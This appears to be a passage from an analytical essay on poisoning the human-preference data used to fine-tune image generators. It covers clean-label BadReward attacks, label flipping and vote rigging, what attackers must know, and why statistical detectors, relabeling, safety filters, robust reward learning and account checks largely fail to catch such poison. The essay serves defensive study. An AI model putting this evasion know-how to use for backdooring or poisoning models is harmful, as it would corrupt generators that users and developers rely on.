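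Duan and colleagues presumably have the data to tell whether PickScore fell because the pictures got worse or because of the content the attack added. Their unpoisoned reward models showed little preference for or against strawberries in pictures of fruit and eyeglasses on old people. If PickScore fell as much for those goals as for blood, the pictures themselves got worse, but the published figures combine all six goals. A more direct test would score the clean generator's pictures of "an old man with eyeglasses" against the prompt "an old man". If they scored as low as the poisoned generator's pictures, the added content would explain the whole fall. Showing the output to people would also help, since the blind study covered only the poisoned training pairs.

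The figures justify ruling out a general collapse. They leave open a moderate loss of quality on trigger prompts.

### Why the anime cats failed

Anime-style cats, the only goal that almost completely failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5, reached 53 percent on SDXL with Flow-GRPO and 83 percent with Diffusion-DPO.

The poisoned reward models did learn to prefer the anime cat, so they were not the problem. The attack raised the share of pairs in which they preferred it from 45 to 91 percent with the CLIP-based design and from 38 to 88 percent with ImageReward. The anime cat's lead in score was smaller than for most other concepts, but so was the lead for eyeglasses, and the eyeglasses attack still reached 87.5 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Flow-GRPO.

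The likelier cause is that choices can't promote what a generator doesn't draw, which is also the rule that keeps a loop's pictures plausible. The clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew no anime cats in 256 pictures, so its true rate was probably below about 1.2 percent and may have been far lower. At a rate of 0.1 percent, only one in 250 of Flow-GRPO's groups of four would contain an anime cat for the poisoned reward to score higher. The clean SDXL drew them 3.9 percent of the time, which puts one in about 15 percent of groups. A fairly low rate can still be enough, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 started at 1.56 percent for "attractive lady" and black skin, and that attack reached 68 percent. Even when Duan and colleagues added "anime style, 2D flat visuals" to the prompt, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 cats they show still look realistic.

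This doesn't fully explain the result with DPO, because DPO needs no samples from the generator. Duan and colleagues suggest that DPO can only move a generator within the range of what it can already draw. But B² did far better with the same goal, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 can learn the style. BadReward may have done worse because its clean-label pairs never show the style openly. Those pairs may be enough to strengthen a style that the generator already draws occasionally, as SDXL did, but not to teach a new one.

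One failed goal isn't conclusive, but it suggests that an attacker's safest targets are things the generator already draws occasionally, because it is likely to draw those reasonably well. A generator with a wider range of styles would give the attacker more such targets.

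## Access to the feedback and detection of tampering

Either attack matters in practice only if developers train on people's choices and an outsider can add to those choices or to the pictures people choose between. The attacker must also know enough about the training, and the tampering must survive the developer's checks. There is much better evidence that developers train on people's choices than there is for the other conditions.

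### Which developers train on preferences

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 well-known image models released since mid-2023. Five, all released between August and December 2025, report preference fine-tuning. Another five, released between July 2023 and May 2025, do not, and the remaining four are unclear. They infer that preference fine-tuning has become standard.

The five models in the survey with reported preference fine-tuning come from four Chinese companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan. The four models for which its use is unclear come from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, so the survey shows little about several of the best-known services. The two generators that Duan and colleagues attack, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are among the five without reported preference fine-tuning.

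Newer reports confirm the practice at Alibaba. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes fairly large-scale training with DPO, followed by a smaller round of reinforcement learning. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for different qualities, each trained on its own set of human annotations. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that this tuning raised the model's rating from 1115 to 1193 on a public site where users vote between pictures from two unnamed models. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 78 points means the tuned model would win about 61 percent of comparisons with the original. If human feedback brings gains of that size, developers have good reason to keep using it.

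Midjourney isn't in the survey, but according to its *Complete Tasks* page, users may choose between two pictures before a release "to help fine-tune and calibrate the new model." The page doesn't explain how the ratings enter training. Neither the page nor the survey shows that a developer repeatedly retrains on the pictures users pick, which is the situation in Wei and Zhang's theory.

### Who can supply choices and pictures

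Midjourney's subscribers can easily submit preferences. Shortly before releasing version 8, the company asked them in *V8 Rating Party!* to repeatedly pick the more beautiful of two pictures. A second request, *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, covered only prompts that ask for written text in the picture, and the company collected those ratings for a single day. A short collection period helps an organised group, because a fixed number of false votes makes up a larger share of one day's ratings than of a month's.

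Midjourney's subscribers do not choose the pictures they rate. The company used random prompts from its community and deliberately included plain and even bad pictures. A dishonest rater could therefore falsify labels, as in Wei and Zhang's attack, but could not submit an altered picture, as BadReward's clean-label version requires. Users of the Pick-a-Pic application were in much the same position, because the application generated the pictures.

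Annotation companies separate the two roles in a similar way. Duan and colleagues used a public dataset from Rapidata, a company that recruits large numbers of people to label data. According to Rapidata's documentation, the customer uploads the pairs of pictures and writes the instruction that labelers see, so a dishonest labeler can vote falsely but cannot add a picture. At Alibaba, the pictures for the reward models came from a common pool of leading generators, and Xu and colleagues describe the people who scored them only as human annotators.

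A clean-label attacker would have to work for the developer, supply it with pictures, or prepare a dataset that the developer downloads. Duan and colleagues assume that the developer collects its preference data from public Internet sources. They acknowledge that access to the annotation workforce is a premise of their attack, "not a verifiable fact." The downloaded dataset seems the most plausible route. A developer who uses someone else's preference data has to trust whoever prepared the pictures, even if the labels are honest.

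Image data can depend on almost as few annotators as the question-and-answer dataset that Wu and colleagues mention, which had 70. Xu and colleagues evaluated their model on a benchmark that relies on a judging network trained on more than 130,000 image–prompt pairs. Eighty professional artists labeled these pairs, an average of 1.25 percent each. The labels are used to evaluate image generators, not to train them.

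### Abuse that has already happened

Midjourney has already received unreliable ratings on a large scale. It stopped giving free computing time for ranking images because of "extensive automation / abuse", according to its notice *Halting free-gpu rewards*. A large group, "perhaps as much as 50%", seemed to be ranking images only for the free hours, and this was starting to hurt the company's systems. The notice does not specify whether the 50 percent refers to users or to ratings. It is undated but mentions personalization as a coming feature, which VentureBeat's *Midjourney v7 launches with voice prompting and faster draft mode* dates to June 2024, so the abuse happened before then.

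People who wanted free hours had no reason to care which picture won, so this wasn't manipulated feedback in the sense used here. The formula for the average honest weight gives its probable effect. Someone who clicks at random gives every picture the same weight, so the covariance with the honest weights is zero. If half of all selections in a self-consuming loop were random, honest users would still gain in each round, but half as much. The incident is worrying mainly because Midjourney collected so many worthless ratings before it acted, and bots that aimed to manipulate the model might have got in just as easily.

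Midjourney later restored the reward, an hour of computing time for each of the 2,000 most active raters every day. Midjourney's *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours* announced a new system for detecting bots and abuse, and warned that users who ranked images with bots or pressed buttons at random might lose their accounts. Gwern, an essayist who took part in the ratings, found it easy to get into the daily top group and inferred that there were too few raters. If this one user's impression is right, a few hundred recruits could supply a noticeable share of the ratings.

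A separate incident resembles the first step in Wei and Zhang's scenario, in which a rival collects pictures from the target's generator. Shotkit's *Rampant Scraper Midjourney Bans Rival AI Firm For Scraping MJ Images* reports that in March 2024 Midjourney accused Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, of harvesting its prompts and pictures. Midjourney staff linked several paid accounts to an employee on Stability AI's data team and banned all of the company's employees. The accusation concerned copying, not false votes, and Midjourney had an unusually obvious warning because the activity disrupted its service for about a day. Recruits who only clicked on pictures would not cause such an outage.

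None of these incidents involved false choices meant to steer a generator, and neither Duan and colleagues nor Wei and Zhang describe a real attack of that kind. The nearest research concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker can do this with high accuracy, then simulates how many votes would move a model up or down the ranking. It counts interactions separately from votes because the attacker abstains when the target model doesn't appear. With 100 models paired at random, a given model appears in one comparison in 50, so casting 1,000 votes would take about 50,000 interactions.

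*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes an attack that wastes fewer comparisons by voting in all of them, including those without the promoted model. This can work because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models also shifts the promoted model's rank. In the paper's simulations, this strategy worked better than voting only in comparisons that included the promoted model.

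Both studies simulated the votes, and they targeted leaderboards rather than generators. A rigged leaderboard misleads the public but doesn't change any model unless a developer trains on the votes. However, an attacker on an image service can skip the hardest step, identifying which model produced an output, since every picture on Midjourney comes from Midjourney. The studies also suggest why rigging might be tempting. If a company cast 22 percent of the votes between two equally good models, always for its own, it would win 61 percent of the comparisons, the same advantage Alibaba gained from reinforcement learning.

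### What the attacker has to know

BadReward's clean-label version works only if the attacker knows the reward model's encoder, which is harder to find out for Alibaba's newer reward models. These are vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and Alibaba fine-tunes them on its own annotations. Versions of such models may be public, but the attacker would have to guess which one the developer started from and how much the fine-tuning changed it.

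Alibaba also no longer trains these models on preference pairs. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs and another on scores from 1 to 5, with pictures from the same generators, and judged that tuning with the second gave better pictures. The reward is now the expected score,

$$R(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,P(s\mid x)$$

where $P(s\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to score $s$ for picture $x$, given the prompt. This takes away one of BadReward's advantages. In a preference pair, a visibly worse rival makes the altered picture's win look decisive. An annotator who scores the altered picture alone gives it perhaps a 5, like any other good picture, and the hidden concept gains only as much as that 5 exceeds the scores of ordinary pictures for the same prompts.

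The rest of Alibaba's training could either weaken or strengthen a poisoned reward. Xu and colleagues use several reward models. They normalise each model's scores within a group of pictures, then add them with fixed weights. Suppose there are three equally weighted reward models, only one is poisoned to favour blood, and one picture in sixteen contains blood. The poisoned model's contribution to that picture's advantage falls from 3.9 to 1.3, while the other two together typically add or subtract about 0.5, so the push towards blood is weaker but still clear. The alignment reward wouldn't necessarily oppose it, because it penalises pictures that omit or contradict part of the prompt, and blood does neither in a picture of an accident.

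Alibaba's selection of prompts might even help the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues generate a group of pictures for each candidate prompt and keep only the prompts with a large enough gap between the best and worst rewards. A poisoned reward model widens that gap whenever only some of the pictures contain the target concept, so the filter would tend to keep prompts with the trigger. After reinforcement learning, they train a final generator to imitate the tuned ones. This step doesn't use the reward models, but it would pass on whatever the tuned generators had learned from them.

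### Looking for poisoned pairs in the data

Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on their own poisoned data. Each detector gives every preference pair an anomaly score and flags the pairs above a threshold, which the researchers set to flag either 1 or 5 percent of honest pairs.

Four detectors apply Mahalanobis distance or Isolation Forest to the encoder's representations, either of the winning picture alone or of the difference between the two pictures. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation lies from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The other two detectors use a reward model trained on clean data. They flag pairs in which the winner's reward, or its lead over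 the loser, is unusually low, because a picture that resembles an unrequested concept should score poorly.

| What the detector examines | Method | AUROC | Poisoned pairs caught at 1% false alarms | Poisoned pairs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning picture | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Winning picture | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the pictures | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
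| Difference between the pictures | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Winner's reward | Low-reward threshold | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Winner's lead in reward | Low-reward threshold | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both Isolation Forest detectors scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate poisoned pairs as slightly more normal than honest ones. This would make sense if the encoder represents the altered pictures as ordinary images of fruit with strawberries or old people with glasses, since neither is rare.

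Even the best detector would hardly affect the attack. At a threshold with 5 percent false alarms, it would remove about 2,245 of 44,900 honest pairs and 214 of 900 poisoned ones, which lowers the poisoned share from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent. In a separate test with strawberries in pictures of fruit, where the attacker controlled the labels, Duan and colleagues found that the shift in the reward model's scores was already at its largest with 1.5 percent of the pairs poisoned. They also warn that the best detector may partly have recognised Flux.1, the generator that made the poisoned pictures, because the honest pictures came from 18 other generators. An attacker could remove that clue by using a mixture of generators.

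Some filters that developers already use to reduce noise might raise the share of poisoned pairs, because they keep only pairs in which one picture is clearly better. BadReward's poisoned pairs are designed to have an obvious winner. If a filter kept the clearer half of the honest pairs and all the poisoned ones, the poisoned share would rise from 2 to almost 4 percent.

The six detectors examine pairs one at a time, so they miss the attack's effect on the collection as a whole. In the earlier example, the 900 poisoned pairs make traffic accidents 21 times as common in the data. A developer could notice the increase by comparing how often phrases appear with their frequency in earlier data or in users' actual prompts, though it would be much harder to see for a common trigger such as "cat". A developer could also compare how two unrelated encoders represent the same picture, since an alteration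 made to fool CLIP may not fool the other one. Neither check was among the six, so how well they work against BadReward is unknown.

### Why fresh labels don't remove the poison

Having new annotators relabel a random sample of pairs works well for detecting false labels. Trained annotators in the ImageReward project agreed with each other 65.3 percent of the time. If that is the normal rate and an attacker had reversed a random fifth of the labels, new annotators would agree with the recorded labels only about 59 percent of the time. A sample of about 400 pairs would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Flips chosen by Wei and Zhang's gap rule would be even easier to find, because almost every honest annotator would contradict them.

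Clean-label poison raises annotator agreement rather than lowering it, because the recorded label is true and new annotators would confirm it. In the blind study by Duan and colleagues, annotators confirmed the label for 91.67 percent of the pairs, far above normal agreement. If such pairs made up 2 percent of a dataset, average agreement would rise from 65.3 to about 65.8 percent, so the data would look slightly more reliable.

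Relabeling would also leave most of the openly poisoned pairs in place. When the preferred picture visibly contained the target concept, annotators chose it over the worse picture in 70.83 percent of pairs, and they flagged none of these pictures as odd. Annotators judge each pair separately and cannot see how often a concept recurs.

### Filtering finished pictures

A service can also check each picture before showing it. Duan and colleagues tested two existing filters, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, on 256 pictures for each of their six attack goals, drawn from both poisoned generators and both tuning methods.

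Q16 stopped 149 of the 159 pictures that contained blood, which reduced the share of all 256 pictures that contained blood and reached the user from 62.11 to 3.91 percent. But it also rejected 43 of the 97 accident pictures without blood. In total it rejected 75 percent of the pictures, and 10 of the 64 it let through contained blood. A service with this filter would refuse most requests for a picture of an accident. The Safety Checker stopped only eight of the pictures with blood, which left the rate at 58.98 percent.

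For the other five concepts, neither filter lowered the rate by more than 2.73 percentage points, and both accepted at least 93.75 percent of the pictures. The filters look for harmful content, and eyeglasses and strawberries are harmless, so this isn't really a failure of the filters. Duan and colleagues make the same point about a method that steers a generator away from unsafe content during generation, since it suppresses only a list of concepts written in advance.

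Comparing how often a concept appears before and after fine-tuning is a better test. In the chief executive example, the share of bald portraits rose from 9 to 92 percent, so twenty portraits from the original generator would contain about two bald people, and twenty from the poisoned one about eighteen. At the original rate, the chance of twelve or more is about one in 60 million. A developer could therefore generate twenty pictures for each of a thousand common phrases before and after fine-tuning, have an image-recognition model list what they contain, and look for jumps. Fine-tuning without an attack also changes what a generator draws, so people would have to decide which jumps were suspicious, but the method would still be a reasonable way to find an unknown trigger.

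Once a developer knows the trigger and the concept, it can try to make the generator forget them. Duan and colleagues caution that such methods may reduce image quality and that they depend on someone having identified the concept.

### Reward learning that tolerates false labels

Some training methods try to limit the harm from false labels without finding them first. Duan and colleagues cite *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) among the methods that use adversarial training or regularisation, which means adding a penalty that discourages certain solutions. A simple regularised version gives every pair $i$ its own correction $\delta_i \ge 0$ and minimises

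$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_{w,i})-r(x_{l,i})+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\,\delta_i\Big]$$

where $x_{w,i}$ is the recorded winner, $x_{l,i}$ the loser, and $\lambda$ the price of a correction. The correction lets the network explain away a label that contradicts everything else it has learned. The best choice of $\delta_i$ is zero as long as the pair pulls on the reward gap with a strength below $\lambda$. Above that, the correction grows just enough to hold the pull at $\lambda$. In effect, no single pair can pull harder than $\lambda$, whereas in ordinary training the strength can approach 1.

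With $\lambda = 0.5$, a false label that ranks a terrible picture above an excellent one has about half its usual influence. This helps against Wei and Zhang's gap rule, because the labels it flips contradict what the reward model would otherwise learn. The method assumes that false labels are a minority among comparable pairs. On a rare subject with 900 poisoned pairs and 45 honest ones, it would reduce the influence of the honest pairs instead.

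Clean-label poison never triggers the correction because the altered picture is better than its rival. The reward model already ranks the pair as labelled, or soon learns to, so the pull stays below the limit. Duan and colleagues argue more generally that most robust methods are designed for random errors, not optimised ones. In their account, regularisation weakens the poisoned signal but does not change its direction, so the reward model still prefers the target concept and reinforcement learning amplifies that preference.

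The other approach is to use an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes one that tolerates a bounded amount of adversarial feedback during reinforcement learning. To rely on the guarantee, a developer would need to know roughly how much of its feedback could be false. Midjourney's guess was "perhaps as much as 50%." If half of all labels were reversed at random, no algorithm could recover people's taste from the data.

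### Checking the accounts

Platforms can also judge the labelers instead of their labels. *Quality Control*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, gives an example in which the program inserts an item with a known correct answer after every ten ordinary ones, warns a user after two mistakes and blocks the account after five. The program can also mark answers given in under three seconds as failed. Someone who chose at random between two options would get about half of the test items wrong and would label about 100 ordinary items before being blocked. Rapidata combines such test items with a trust score for each labeler, according to Duan and colleagues.

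These checks assume that a bad labeler makes mistakes on easy items. Bots and bored people do, and recruits who follow the gap rule probably do too, because the rule has them answer the easiest questions wrongly. The assumption fails for someone who votes honestly except when a picture contains glasses. In BadReward's clean-label version, the labelers are honest, so their accounts would pass every check.

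Test questions with known answers also have limited use when raters are judging taste. Midjourney told its raters to choose according to their own aesthetic preferences, so there is no correct answer to check against. Its bot detection and its warning about random clicking are sensible because they address how raters behave rather than what they like.

Account checks also fail if a blocked user can open another account. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told Gizmodo that the company had stopped free trials because of "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts." Ranking pairs required a subscription, according to Midjourney's *Earn Free Hours*. A subscription deters people who only want free pictures, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a rival company, which could pay for hundreds of accounts out of an ordinary marketing budget. Limiting how many ratings from each account enter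 the training data would at least force a rival to pay for more accounts.

### Honest minority tastes

The main objection to removing unusual feedback is that it can also remove feedback from honest people with unusual taste. The best detector in Duan and colleagues' test removes 2,245 honest pairs to catch 214 poisoned ones. Those honest pairs are not a random sample, because the detector selects pictures that are far from the average. If 1 percent of the data, or 449 pairs, were pictures in the style of woodcuts, the detector could remove all of them.

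Robust reward learning has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose all the feedback is honest and 73 percent of people prefer picture A to picture B. Ordinary training predicts that A wins 73 percent of the time. With the correction above and $\lambda = 0.5$, the prediction rises to about 82 percent, because the method treats some of the minority's honest choices as errors. The generator then favours A more than people do.

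In a self-consuming loop, removing a minority of users can eliminate a style. In the earlier two-picture example with very large menus, users who prefer B by ten to one keep it in the output if they make more than 5.3 percent of the selections. A platform that excluded the accounts that agree least with the majority would remove these users first, and B would gradually disappear, which is the kind of harm an attacker might intend.

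The objection is strongest against filters that judge votes by how far they differ from the majority, since a sincere minority and a group of saboteurs can vote identically. It has little force against checks for automated clicking, caps on ratings per account, or searches for altered pixels, because none of these depends on which picture a user liked. A platform could therefore start with these checks and use disagreement only as a reason to look more closely at an account.

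Personalization partly solves this problem. Some tasks on Midjourney's site build a profile of one user's taste, so an unusual preference changes what that person sees without shifting everyone else's pictures the same way. A false vote that affected only the voter's own profile would harm nobody else. A company could then be stricter about the feedback it uses for the shared generator, although newcomers without a profile would still see only what the majority likes.
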